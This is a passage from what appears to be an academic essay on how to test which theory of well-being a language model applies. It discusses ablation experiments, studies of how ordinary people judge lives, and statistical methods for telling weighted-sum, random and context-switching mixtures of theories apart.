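The researchers also built a finer control from pairs of directions. They looked for directions along which activations varied a lot when they pushed the model toward one theory and little when they pushed it toward the other, rather than using a difference of means. By adjusting the scores along these directions, they could set a target share for utilitarianism, and Llama stayed within five percentage points of every target.

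These results show that researchers can control which theory a model names, but not that they had found the theory behind its judgments. They chose the units for their connection to the theories' names, so blocking those units would be expected to change the names in the responses. The explanations usually changed too. In samples of 100 responses each from Llama and Vicuna, human raters judged that the explanation fitted the named theory in 81% and 85% of cases, respectively. But the main measure was which theory a response named, not which option it favored, and Freedman and Toni found that the reason a model names can differ from what drives its choice.

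Yuan and colleagues used questions about which of two situations was more pleasant to find utilitarian heads, so some heads carried information about pleasantness. A model that enacted hedonism would need this information, but any model that understands descriptions of people's lives probably carries it, whatever theory it follows.

### The same test for theories of well-being

A test of the three theories would need separate directions for pleasure, preference satisfaction and objective goods. Because the three usually occur together, a direction based on happy and unhappy lives would probably mix them. The tester should write descriptions that change one at a time:

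- **Pleasure:** a woman who wanted to spend Sunday at a lake does so, and either enjoys it or is bored.
- **Preference satisfaction:** a man wants the council to name a bridge after his mother. After he moves abroad, it either does so or chooses another name, and he never hears which.
- **Objective goods:** a clerk who neither wants nor enjoys a mathematics course learns either to understand proofs or only to recite them.

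The tester would compute a direction from each set and check it on new descriptions. Scores along the pleasure direction should rise with enjoyment and stay level when only the person's desires change. The tester would then ask about the poet, the telephone directory and the clerk's courses while ablating one direction at a time. The tester would also ablate a random direction to see how much any ablation changes the answers, and ask unrelated questions, such as ones about the sizes of animals, to see whether the model still works normally.

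| Ablation that changes the verdicts | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Pleasure only | Hedonism |
| Preference satisfaction only | A preference theory |
| Objective goods, with or without pleasure | An objective-list theory |
| Preference satisfaction and at least one other | A theory with several goods, or a mixture of theories |
| Different directions in different contexts | A standard that changes with context |
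| None | The model does not use these directions, or uses other representations as well |

In the directory case, a hedonist model may predict that the man will enjoy the copying because he wants to do it. Ablating the preference direction would then change the model's verdict by changing its estimate of his pleasure. To rule this out, the tester can state exactly how much he enjoys the work and check whether the ablation changes the pleasure score in later layers.

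The model might instead have a general direction for "good for her" that combines everything it treats as a benefit. Ablating that direction would disrupt every verdict without revealing which things the model treats as benefits. Cho and colleagues suspect that models confuse different kinds of goodness partly because people use the word "good" for all of them, and models could confuse pleasure, satisfied desires and friendship for the same reason.

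The causal standard for enacting a theory requires an intervention because a model may not use all the information that a researcher can decode from it. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores along the direction for price correlated at .77 with the prices of a new set of objects. Yet altering this direction had no consistent effect on the model's estimates of what the objects in the test sentences were worth. Cho and colleagues think this was because those estimates followed prices so poorly to begin with. The model represented information about price but made little use of it in its answers. Similarly, a researcher could easily find a direction for pleasure in a model whose verdicts about well-being depend on something else.

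A failed ablation is not conclusive either, because the model may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy makes no difference. The experiments by Cho and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues used open models, most of them small, and the results may not hold for the larger closed models that many people ask for advice. The largest closed models that Cho and colleagues tested, for instance, did not confuse morality with grammar in their ratings.

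Even a successful ablation test could leave open whether a model weighs pleasure against friendship in every verdict. If ablating the pleasure direction and ablating the friendship direction both change its verdicts, the model may weigh the two each time, or it may judge some lives only by pleasure and others only by friendship. In either case, a large set of its verdicts would depend on both directions.

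## One pluralist theory or several theories

A model might favor pleasure when it judges the old poet's fan letters, the man's wishes when it judges the telephone directory, and achievement when it judges the shipyard book. These verdicts could come from three separate theories or from a single theory on which all three things are good. Similarly, a shopper who buys the cheaper coat one year and the warmer coat the next may weigh price against warmth the same way both times and choose differently only because the coats on offer have changed.

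### Pluralist and hybrid theories

A pluralist theory counts several things as good in themselves for a person. Any objective-list theory with more than one entry is pluralist. A pluralist could also include satisfied desires on the list, along with pleasure and achievement. On that theory, a man who badly wants to copy out the telephone directory gets some good from doing it, but a pleasant evening could still be better for him.

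On a hybrid theory, by contrast, an achievement is good for someone only if she wants or enjoys it. The table scores four possible lives for a scientist who may or may not enjoy her work and may or may not solve an important problem. When she doesn't enjoy the work, she also doesn't care whether she solves the problem. Enjoyment is worth 2 points and achievement is worth 1.

| Her life | Hedonism | Pluralist theory | Hybrid theory |
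|---|---|---|---|
| No enjoyment, no achievement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoyment only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Achievement only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enjoyment and achievement | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A tester who never asks about a joyless, unwanted achievement can't tell the pluralist theory from the hybrid one.

A pluralist theory of well-being needs stable trade-offs between its goods to be testable. Suppose a model can give achievement a different weight in each verdict. When one life contains more pleasure and another more achievement, either verdict will then fit the model's list of goods, so the list can't predict which life the model will judge better.

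If a model makes stable trade-offs between goods, each verdict limits what its later verdicts can be. Suppose a unit of pleasure counts for 1 and a unit of achievement for *w*. If the model prefers two extra units of pleasure to one extra unit of achievement, *w* must be less than 2. If it later prefers one extra unit of achievement to three extra units of pleasure, *w* must be more than 3, so no single value of *w* fits both choices.

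The exchange rate need not be the same for everyone. An extra hour of pleasure may matter more to someone who is miserable than to someone who already enjoys most of her days. But the rate has to depend on the lives the model is comparing, not on how the tester words the question. Some pluralists doubt that achievement and friendship have any precise exchange rate, but they can still accept the weaker requirement that verdicts on clear cases stay the same and that adding more of a good never makes a life worse. Ford and colleagues' price experiment suggests that models will have difficulty maintaining even approximate trade-offs.

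### How people judge lives

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so people's judgments are a natural comparison. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues tested all three theories on people with no training in philosophy. The researchers found no earlier experiment that did so.

In their first study, 1,253 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied his happiness, his achievement or how closely his career matched the one he wanted, and kept the other two fixed. In one story, for example, Richard is a celebrated painter who had always wanted to be a professional athlete. Participants rated how well Richard's life went for him, from 1 ("not well at all") to 7 ("very well"). The table shows the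 average ratings.

| What the researchers varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Satisfied preferences | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Happiness made the largest difference, but only because of the stories in which Richard was sad. Moving from neutral to high raised the average rating by 0.9 points for happiness, 0.8 for achievement and 1.0 for satisfied preferences. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that people may give happiness most weight when someone has very little of it. However, ratings close to 7 also leave little room for differences at the top.

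Participants rated Richard no lower when he had wanted a different career than when he had never wanted any career in particular. This result is hard to reconcile with most preference theories, on which a frustrated desire makes a life go worse.

In the achievement stories, Richard loves painting and doesn't care about achievement or recognition. Participants still rated his life 1.3 points higher when he became famous than when he remained obscure. On a hybrid theory, fame he doesn't care about should do him little good. But the obscure painter also has to support himself by other means, so he may have less money and less time to paint.

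The happiness stories have a similar problem. The painter is sad because he feels he never lived up to his promise. A preference theorist could rate his well-being lower because of the failed ambition rather than the sadness.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 1,128 people and set happiness against one of the other two goods. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town. She is cheerful all day and has fun bowling with her friends, but she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris and would still choose that life. In the opposite story, she is the famous ballerina and would choose no other life, but she feels bad from the moment she wakes up. Other participants read about a doctor or a business owner. Again, each person rated only one story.

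| The person's life | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Happy, but without what she wants | 5.57 |
| Happy, but unsuccessful | 5.02 |
| Successful, but unhappy | 3.89 |
| Has what she wants, but unhappy | 3.71 |

The researchers conclude that ordinary people are pluralists who think that happiness counts most. But the stories don't isolate happiness. Happy Jenny has friends to go bowling with, while unhappy Jenny spends her weekends with celebrities she feels she has to impress. An objective-list theorist who values friendship might also prefer the small town. Bronsteen and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can be sure the happy Jenny is as happy as the satisfied Jenny is satisfied. If the stories describe great misery but only modest success, happiness will look more important than it is.

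For this reason, they trusted a regression more. They had also asked participants how happy and how successful each person was and whether she got what she wanted, and they used these ratings to predict the rating of her life. In the stories that set happiness against satisfied preferences, the standardized weights were 0.66 for happiness, 0.18 for success and 0.09 for getting what she wanted. In the stories that set happiness against success, the weights were 0.57 for happiness, 0.20 for success and 0.41 for getting what she wanted.

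Happiness had the largest weight both times, but the weight of Jenny getting what she wanted fell from 0.41 to 0.09 when the stories changed. The regressions controlled for which kind of story each person had read, so the weights mostly reflect disagreements between people who read the same kind, which may partly explain the drop. Someone who views Jenny's life favorably may rate both her happiness and her well-being higher for that reason alone. The weights therefore don't show how much an increase in happiness would raise a person's rating of a life.

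Neither study set satisfied preferences against achievement, so the results do not show which of those two people value more.

Earlier experiments by the philosophers Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron in 2019 also found that feelings counted most. As Bronsteen and colleagues describe them, participants read about a man who is cheerful only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. They rated him before and after learning about the deception. His feelings affected the ratings much more than his circumstances did, although his circumstances affected ratings of "doing well" more than ratings of "happy". In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron varied feelings and circumstances separately. Good circumstances had what they called a "sizeable" effect, but a much smaller one than good feelings. They did not test preferences.

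### What an average can hide

Because each person rated only one story, the average ratings can't show that any of them is a pluralist. The same averages could come from a mix of people who each care about only one thing.

Suppose 85% of participants are hedonists, who give happy Jenny a 6 and unhappy Jenny a 3.3. The other 15% are preference theorists, who give her a 6 when she has what she wants and a 3.3 when she doesn't. The average for the happy but unsatisfied Jenny is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 3.3, or 5.6. The average for the satisfied but unhappy Jenny is 0.85 × 3.3 + 0.15 × 6, or 3.7. These almost exactly match the published averages, even though nobody in this imaginary group thinks more than one thing is good for a person.

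The spread of the ratings is consistent with the mix described above, but it rules out some others. Suppose 70% of participants were hedonists and 30% were preference theorists, and both groups rated lives at either 7 or 2.3. The average ratings would be the same, but the ratings of each story would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The published standard errors, with about 280 people for each type of life, imply a standard deviation of about 1.3, so most participants gave less extreme ratings than people in this mix would. The earlier mix would produce a standard deviation of about 1.0, and ordinary disagreement could account for the difference.

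The regression has the same weakness, because it also pools everyone's answers. If some people judge Jenny only by her happiness and others only by whether she got what she wanted, both ratings will predict well-being in the combined data.

A later experiment shows that this can happen. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron described two contented men, one of whom does serious wrong, to each of 283 people. In one pair, Simon owns a plantation where slaves live in harsh conditions, and Bernard is a doctor who has cured many people. Both have close families, enjoy their days and sleep well. Participants rated how far they agreed that each man was happy, was doing well and led a good life.

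On average, participants rated the wrongdoers 0.43 standard deviations lower on "doing well". But most gave both men the same rating, and about a quarter accounted for the whole difference. So most people gave virtue no weight in well-being, while a minority gave it some. The same average could have arisen if everyone had given virtue a small weight. Kneer and Haybron could distinguish these cases only because each participant rated both men.

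Participants saw both men on the same screen, which may have encouraged them to give matching scores. The men were also equally happy, so the ratings can't show whether the minority would have weighed virtue against happiness or judged well-being by virtue alone.

The experiment also gives a reason to word such questions carefully. Participants rated the wrongdoers a standard deviation lower on "leads a good life", even though most participants thought the wrongdoers were doing just as well. Kneer and Haybron argue that "a good life" usually covers everything that matters in a life, including morality. A tester who asks a model whether Simon "had a good life" may therefore get a moral judgment instead of one about his well-being.

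### What models could learn from people and developers

A model could learn either pattern from human text. Suppose all its training text came from writers of whom 85% were hedonists and 15% were preference theorists. It might learn to imitate individual writers, and so judge Jenny as a hedonist would in most conversations and as a preference theorist would in the rest. Or it might blend what it had read and give her an intermediate rating every time, as a pluralist would, even though none of the writers was a pluralist. Later training could change the result, for instance by teaching the model to give the most common answer.

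The text also comes from groups with different views. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of professional philosophers accepted an objective-list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism, with more than one answer allowed. In the survey, 77% also said they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. A model's judgments might therefore resemble a layperson's when the prompt is a plain story about a ballet teacher and a philosopher's when the question contains the phrase "prudential value". A tester could check this by changing only the vocabulary.

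Developers add guidance that mentions several goods without ranking them. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". They accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", which resembles an informed-preference theory. They want people to come away "feeling better off", which a hedonist would welcome. They also count honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth as signs of real care, which resemble entries on an objective list.

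All of this fits a pluralist theory, but the word "appropriate" doesn't specify the weights. Suppose a lonely man talks to Claude every evening, feels much better for it, and has stopped seeing his friends. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and Carlsmith recommend that Claude provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is sensible advice if he can have both, but it doesn't settle how much comfort would make up for the loss of a friend. The vagueness seems partly deliberate, since they don't want Claude "imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals".

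On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized its guidance under five headings. The first is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and showing care. These are values for a model's conduct, not a theory of what makes a life go well, but two of them resemble ideas from such theories. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of the first value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", which sounds like a preference theory. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the autonomy on Hooker's list. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, mentions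 an intention to optimize responses for "user benefit", a phrase that a supporter of any of the three theories could accept.

Examples could settle the trade-offs that general principles leave open, but only if the examples are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, they share the weakness of the question about whether to call an old friend, which has the same answer under every theory.

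One example does involve a conflict, but between two of the user's own wishes. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception and, if he says yes, order the cake. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask. A preference theorist would need to know whether his standing wish or his present craving counts for more. OpenAI leaves that to the user and doesn't assign either wish a weight in his well-being.

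The wording of these documents is poor evidence of how models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution all the time.

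### Giving the stories to a model

A model can judge every story many times without remembering the others, which no participant in the folk studies did. Because all the judgments come from one respondent, differences between people can't explain variation among them. No published study appears to have given a language model these stories, or similar ones, for this purpose.

The tester would first have to fix the stories so that Jenny has the same friends in every version and nobody's sadness comes from a failed ambition. The characters and plots should also be new, because models may have trained on the originals. The tester should then add the missing comparison between preferences and achievement. For example, two equally contented women both wanted to run a village dance school. One does, while the other became a celebrated ballerina instead and has never cared about her fame. A preference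 theorist would judge that the first woman's life is going better, a pluralist who gives achievement enough weight would choose the second, and a hedonist would call it a tie.

The tester could then write 27 lives, one for each combination of three levels of happiness, three of satisfied preferences and three of achievement. The model would rate five paraphrases of each life, 20 times per paraphrase, giving 2,700 ratings, each in a separate conversation. In other conversations, the tester would ask only how happy each person is. If the model rates the ballerina as happier when she is famous, even though the story keeps her happiness the same, then hedonism could still explain a higher rating for her life.

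The individual ratings matter more than their average. Suppose a model rates the happy but unsatisfied Jenny 100 times and the average is 5.6. If it gives 60 sixes and 40 fives, it probably reaches a similar judgment each time, as a pluralist would. If it gives 87 sixes and 13 threes, it may be judging her by her happiness in most conversations and by her frustrated ambition in the others. At a temperature of 0, the model will usually repeat its rating, so the tester should instead look at the probability it assigns to each number from 1 to 7. Developers of closed models don't always reveal these probabilities, but anyone can obtain them from an open model.

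The wording could also produce two clumps of ratings. If all the threes come from one of the five paraphrases, the model may be reacting to a phrase. To investigate further, the tester can ask about both versions of Jenny in the same conversation. A model that adopts one theory per conversation should give happy Jenny a 6 and satisfied Jenny a 3 in most conversations, and the reverse in the rest. A pluralist model should give them about 5.6 and 3.7 nearly every time. A model may adjust its second rating to fit its first, so the tester should vary the order and compare the results with those from separate conversations.

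A pluralist theory needs consistent trade-offs as well as steady ratings. Starting from one middling life, the tester could divide each good into small, equal steps and find which exchanges the model rates as neither better nor worse. Suppose it rates one step of happiness as equal to two steps of achievement, and one step of achievement as equal to two steps of satisfied preferences. It should then rate one step of happiness as equal to about four steps of satisfied preferences. If it rates one step of happiness as equal to only one step of satisfied preferences, no fixed set of weights describes its judgments around that life. The ratios could differ for a much more miserable life without contradiction, because happiness may reasonably count for more there.

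To distinguish a pluralist theory from a hybrid one, the tester would increase a person's achievement in two versions of her life. In the first she wants and enjoys her success, and in the second she does neither. If the model's well-being rating rises in both, that favors a pluralist theory, and if it rises only in the first, that favors a hybrid.

A model that passes all these checks might still be combining several theories rather than applying one pluralist theory. It could score each life under hedonism, a preference theory and an objective-list theory, then add the scores using fixed weights. Its ratings would be identical to those of a pluralist who thinks that pleasure, satisfied desires and the listed goods are all good in themselves.

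## Three kinds of mixture and how to tell them apart

A model could mix theories of well-being in three ways. It could add up the theories' scores with fixed weights, so that every theory contributes to every verdict. It could pick one theory at random each time someone asks. Or it could use hedonism in some settings and a preference theory in others. A tester who records only how often the model sides with each theory may not be able to tell which kind of mixture produced the answers.

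Let *S*_k(*x*) be the score theory *k* gives option *x*, and let *P*_k(*x*) be the probability that a follower of theory *k* picks *x*. If followers never make mistakes, *P*_k is 1 for the theory's best option and 0 for the rest.

- Weighted sum: each theory has a weight *w*_k, and the model picks the option with the highest total, *S*(*x*) = Σ *w*_k *S*_k(*x*).
- Random selection: on each occasion the model uses theory *k* with probability π_k, so Pr(*x*) = Σ π_k *P*_k(*x*).
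- Context switching: each context *c* has its own theory *k*(*c*), which the model always follows there, so Pr(*x* | *c*) = *P*_k(c)(*x*).

Wasson and colleagues tested whether a model draws one of several moral rankings each time it chooses. This is a form of random selection, with rankings in place of theories.

### A compromise between two theories

Suppose the man who wants to copy out the telephone directory is planning his evenings for the next year. He can dance every evening (A), copy every evening (B) or divide his evenings between the two (C). Plan C scores a little more than half on each theory, because dancing is more fun when he doesn't do it every night and because he can start with the pages he most wants to copy. The tester asks which plan would be best for the man.

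| Plan | Hedonism | Preference theory | Sum with weights of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dance every evening | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: copy every evening | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: divide the evenings | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A model that uses the weighted sum always picks C. A model that selects a theory at random, with equal probabilities, picks A half the time, B half the time and never C, because neither theory ranks C first. A model that switches theories with context always picks A in one kind of context and always picks B in the other.

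If the two sorts of context are equally common and the tester pools the answers, switching also produces half A and half B, just as random selection does. Counting the answers separately for each context reveals the difference if the tester has sorted the contexts by the right feature. Suppose the model follows hedonism whenever a request mentions feelings, but the tester sorts requests into careers and family. If feelings come up equally often in both, the model will choose A half the time in both and appear to choose at random. The tester can check for this by sending the same prompt many times. A switching model will keep giving the same answer, while random selection will produce both. The temperature has to be above 0 for this test, because at 0 even a model that otherwise selects at random would usually repeat its answer.

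The test also depends on how good the compromise is. If C scored 4 on both theories, it would lose under the weighted sum too, so a model that never picked it might still be adding up scores. Unequal weights cause a similar problem. If C scores 6 on both, it has the highest weighted sum only when hedonism gets between 40% and 60% of the weight. At 70%, A scores 7 and the model picks it every time, as a pure hedonist would.

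Raising the compromise C to 8 on both theories distinguishes the two, because the model with 70% of its weight on hedonism will change to C while the pure hedonist will still pick A. The same change distinguishes a model that switches theories from one whose weights shift with context. A model might put 70% of its weight on hedonism when comforting someone and 30% when helping with a plan. With C at 6, it picks A in the first context and B in the second, like a model that switches theories. With C at 8, it picks C in both contexts, while the model that switches theories still picks A in the first and B in the second.

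Choices between A and B alone could not show any of this. The weighted sum gives them equal scores, so if a model used it and broke ties at random, its answers would look like random selection. Pairs that include the compromise, C, are more useful. The weighted sum always favors C over A, whereas random selection picks each half the time.

### What survives when choices are noisy

Real models do not always pick the option with the highest score. A common way to represent this is to make better options more likely without making them certain:

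Pr(*x*) = exp(*S*(*x*)/τ) / Σ_y exp(*S*(*y*)/τ)

The sum runs over all the options *y*, and τ is the amount of noise. When τ is close to 0, the best option is nearly always chosen, and when τ is very large, all the options are about equally likely. The table applies this formula to the man's three plans.

| | No noise | τ = 2 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: picks C | 100% | 45% | 38% |
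| Random selection: picks C | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| Switching: picks A in hedonist contexts | 100% | 88% | 63% |
| Switching: picks A in the other contexts | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Random selection: picks A in either sort of context | 50% | 44% | 36% |

Noise quickly weakens the evidence from the compromise because C wins the weighted sum by only one point, while each theory prefers its own favorite to C by four. At τ = 2, about 20 independent answers can distinguish the weighted sum from random selection with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. At τ = 5, the tester needs about 260. Noise weakens the difference between contexts more slowly. Even at τ = 5, about 30 answers, half from each sort of context, would distinguish switching from random selection. With a noisy model, a tester would therefore need many more answers, or a better compromise, to detect a weighted sum than to detect switching.

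### When the data determine the weights

A tester who knows which kind of mixture a model uses may still be unable to work out the weights. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it would produce different patterns of data. If two values of a weight predict exactly the same answers, collecting more answers of the same kind will not show which value is correct.

Suppose a model chooses at random between hedonism and a preference theory, and answers a two-option request on which they disagree. It sides with hedonism 70% of the time. It might use hedonism 70% of the time and never make mistakes, but it might also be a hedonist that often guesses. If it guesses between the two options with probability ε, the chance that it sides with hedonism is

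Pr(hedonist answer) = π(1 − ε/2) + (1 − π)(ε/2)

where π is the probability that it uses hedonism. This equals 70% if π is 0.7 and ε is 0, if π is 0.75 and ε is 0.2, and if π is 1 and ε is 0.6. No number of answers to this request could decide between them.

Requests on which the theories agree can settle the matter by showing how often the model guesses, though they can't distinguish the theories on their own. Both theories recommend calling an old friend, so a model that recommends it only 90% of the time must be guessing 20% of the time, since half of its guesses will be right. With ε fixed at 0.2, π must be 0.75. The method assumes that the model guesses equally often whether or not the theories agree, but it may guess more on difficult requests.

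The cases of the poet, the directory and the clerk can be used to test whether a model is choosing at random among three theories. Only a hedonist answers yes about the poet, only a preference theorist answers yes about the directory, and only an objective-list theorist like Hooker picks the mathematics course. If a model selects one of these theories at random with fixed probabilities and makes no mistakes, the shares of those three answers equal the three probabilities and must add up to 100%. Shares of 60%, 50% and 70% would rule out this kind of random selection but not a weighted sum, since someone who values pleasure, satisfied desires and understanding could give all three answers every time.

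The weights in a weighted sum are harder to recover. If the model chooses C over both A and B once, the tester learns only that hedonism has between 40% and 60% of the weight, and has to vary the compromise to narrow the range. The weights also depend on the units of the scores. If a tester doubles all of hedonism's scores and halves its weight, every choice stays the same. "Hedonism has a weight of 0.6" therefore means nothing until the tester has decided how many points of pleasure equal one point of satisfied preference. Deciding this doesn't settle whether the weight could also be a degree of belief in hedonism.

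### What an intermediate weight means

Economists faced the same problem with choices between gambles. In expected utility theory, a person values each prize, multiplies that value by the chance of winning the prize and adds up the results. In prospect theory, she judges outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, gives losses more weight than gains and distorts the probabilities. Experimenters usually compared the two theories over a whole set of choices and picked one. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, allowed each theory to explain part of the data.

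They gave 158 people at the University of Central Florida 60 pairs of gambles each, with prizes of up to $16 once they included the money each person started with. Some people saw the prizes as gains, some as losses and some as both. The researchers then looked for the parameters of each theory, and the probability π of expected utility theory, that made the 9,311 recorded choices most likely:

ln *L* = Σ_i ln[ π *L*_i(expected utility) + (1 − π) *L*_i(prospect) ]

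Here *L*_i is the probability that a theory gives to choice *i*. The best estimate of π was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.69. A conventional test of one theory against the other had strongly favored prospect theory. An economist who had to choose one theory would therefore have discarded expected utility theory, even though it described about half the choices.

The mixture also changed the estimates within prospect theory. When Harrison and Rutström fitted that theory to everyone's choices, losses counted only 1.4 times as much as gains. In the mixture, where the theory had to explain only some of the choices, losses counted 5.8 times as much. Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor found a larger change in field experiments in developing countries. When fitted alone, each theory led to similar conclusions about people's attitudes to risk. When both could explain part of the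 data, the people who followed expected utility theory appeared to avoid risk and those who followed prospect theory appeared to seek it. Similarly, a tester who fits an objective-list theory of well-being to all of a model's verdicts might get the wrong weights for friendship and achievement if the model follows that theory only some of the time.

The 0.55 could mean that 55% of people follow expected utility theory, that everyone follows it 55% of the time, or that people consider both criteria in a single choice. Harrison and Rutström deliberately left the interpretation open. When they let π vary with personal characteristics such as age and sex, the predictions did not fall into two sharp groups, which is some evidence against there being two distinct types of people.

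An intermediate value might also mean that neither theory is right. The economist Richard Quandt argued in 1974 that such a value could arise because people follow some unknown third theory, which a mixture of the two happens to approximate. Harrison and Rutström replied that he was assuming a single process behind all the choices, and that the value has a direct interpretation if there are two. That is true, but the value can't show that there are two processes.

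Quandt's worry is serious for well-being because the third theory might be pluralism. Suppose a model gives pleasure and satisfied desires equal weight and answers 100 requests, each with one option that is more pleasant and another that satisfies a stronger desire. If the difference in pleasure is larger than the difference in desire satisfaction in 50 of them, the model will choose the more pleasant option, as a hedonist would, half the time. Someone who fits random selection to these answers will estimate π at 0.5, although the model never chose a theory at random.

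A tester can distinguish a weighted sum from random selection by varying how much pleasure is at stake when hedonism and the preference theory disagree. A model that uses a weighted sum will follow hedonism when a lot of pleasure is at stake and the preference theory when little is. A model that selects a theory at random and rarely makes mistakes will follow hedonism half the time in both cases. The tester should therefore look at when the model follows each theory as well as how often.

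A mixture's weights also don't measure how well it fits. Two theories can get equal weights even if both fit poorly. Harrison himself later doubted one version of prospect theory, arguing with Swarthout in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that it would have to explain the data much better than it did for anyone to take it seriously.

### Different rules in different contexts

Psychologists have a similar dispute about whether people choose from a "toolbox" of simple strategies or use one strategy for everything. Someone judging which of two used cars will last longer might compare them on the most informative clue, such as mileage, and consider the next clue only if they tie. Or she might add up all the clues, weighted by importance. Critics complained that toolbox theories could not be refuted, because a psychologist could always explain an awkward result by adding another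 tool. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this "strategy sprawl" and propose a way to control it.

One experiment that they reanalyzed closely resembles context switching. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had taught people to use wind speed to predict how fast a wildfire would spread. The fire spread quickly in very light and very strong winds and slowly in moderate winds, so the correct rule was U-shaped. For one group, examples from the falling side of the U appeared mostly in one color and examples from the rising side mostly in another. These people could learn the whole U or two simpler rules, one for each color, and both methods gave similar answers during training.

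The experimenters then showed everyone the same new examples in both colors. Someone who had learned the U should ignore the color, while someone with two rules should give different predictions for the same wind speed. Scheibehenne and colleagues found clear evidence of two rules in 8 of the 24 people in this group. In a second group, for whom color and wind speed were unrelated, one person's answers fitted two rules better.

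To find out whether a language model has a separate theory for each context, a tester has to ask about exactly the same life in each one. Chen and colleagues did not do this, since their Reddit forums contained different dilemmas. In the wildfire results, people with the same training learned different rules, so language models may also differ from one another.

Pooling answers from several models could hide such differences. In a simulation by Scheibehenne and colleagues, 18 of 20 imaginary people always used one strategy and the other two always used another. The analysis of the whole group strongly favored a toolbox of strategies, even though each person used only one.

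### Why a flexible mixture can fit almost any choices

The more freedom a mixture has, the less its fit reveals. The most general result about this comes from McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*. They studied choice models of the form

Pr(*i*) = ∫ *L*(*i*; α) d*G*(α), where *L*(*i*; α) = exp(*x*_i · α) / Σ_j exp(*x*_j · α)

Here *x*_i lists the features of option *i*, α lists the weight of each feature, and *G* describes how those weights vary from one person or occasion to another. The weighted sum and random selection in the dancing example both fit this form, with an option's hedonist score and preference score as its features. If α always gives the two scores equal weight, the formula describes a weighted sum. If α gives all the weight to the hedonist score half the time and to the preference score the other half, it describes random selection.

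McFadden and Train proved that, with a suitable choice of features and of *G*, the formula can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model arbitrarily closely. In a random-utility model, the chooser always picks the option with the highest utility, but the utilities vary in ways the observer can't see. The proof assumes some mild conditions, including that utilities change smoothly with the options' features and that exact ties never happen.

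Economists want this flexibility for practical predictions, and McFadden and Train applied their method to the demand for alternative vehicles. But it is a problem for testing theories of well-being, because a tester who can keep redefining the features and the distribution will eventually get a good fit whether or not the language model responds to pleasure, desires or achievement. The theorem also does not give the number of features needed for a good approximation, and McFadden and Train note that the data may not identify the parameters.

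Drawing a ranking at random for each choice cannot produce some patterns of preference. Suppose a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each 90% of the time. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of these preferences, so random drawing could make the three percentages add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 270%. Unrestricted context switching could still explain this pattern by assigning a different theory to the context in which each pair appeared.

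Switching between theories can easily fit noise. Suppose a model answers by tossing a coin. A tester asks it five yes-or-no questions in each of 20 contexts, and hedonism and a preference theory give opposite answers to all of them. For each context, the tester then picks whichever theory fits better. That theory always matches at least three of the five answers, and on average it matches 69% of them. If the tester had to choose one theory for all 100 answers, it would match about 54% on average. On new questions, both methods would be right 50% of the time. The extra 15 points come from choosing a theory separately for each context after seeing the answers.

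The theories themselves can also be flexible. An objective-list theorist can adjust the weights on the list, a preference theorist can switch between actual and informed desires, and a hedonist can revise her estimate of how much somebody enjoys dancing. If the tester makes these adjustments after seeing the model's verdicts, even a mixture of two theories may fit nearly any set of verdicts.

### When a fit is meaningful

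These failures suggest four conditions. The first is that the requests must separate every theory in the mixture from the others. Scheibehenne and colleagues tested whether to add a third strategy to their analysis of an earlier decision experiment. This strategy often gave the same answers as the others, so even a person who used it for all 48 relevant choices would have provided only moderate evidence for it. Similarly, requests that separate hedonism from preference theories could still leave the weight on an objective-list theory almost undetermined.

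Harrison and Rutström warn that questions designed to make one theory fail might not represent behavior more broadly. Separating cases have this drawback, since few users ask about copying out telephone directories. A tester should therefore also include ordinary requests, to measure noise and to check whether the weights estimated from the separating cases predict the model's everyday advice.

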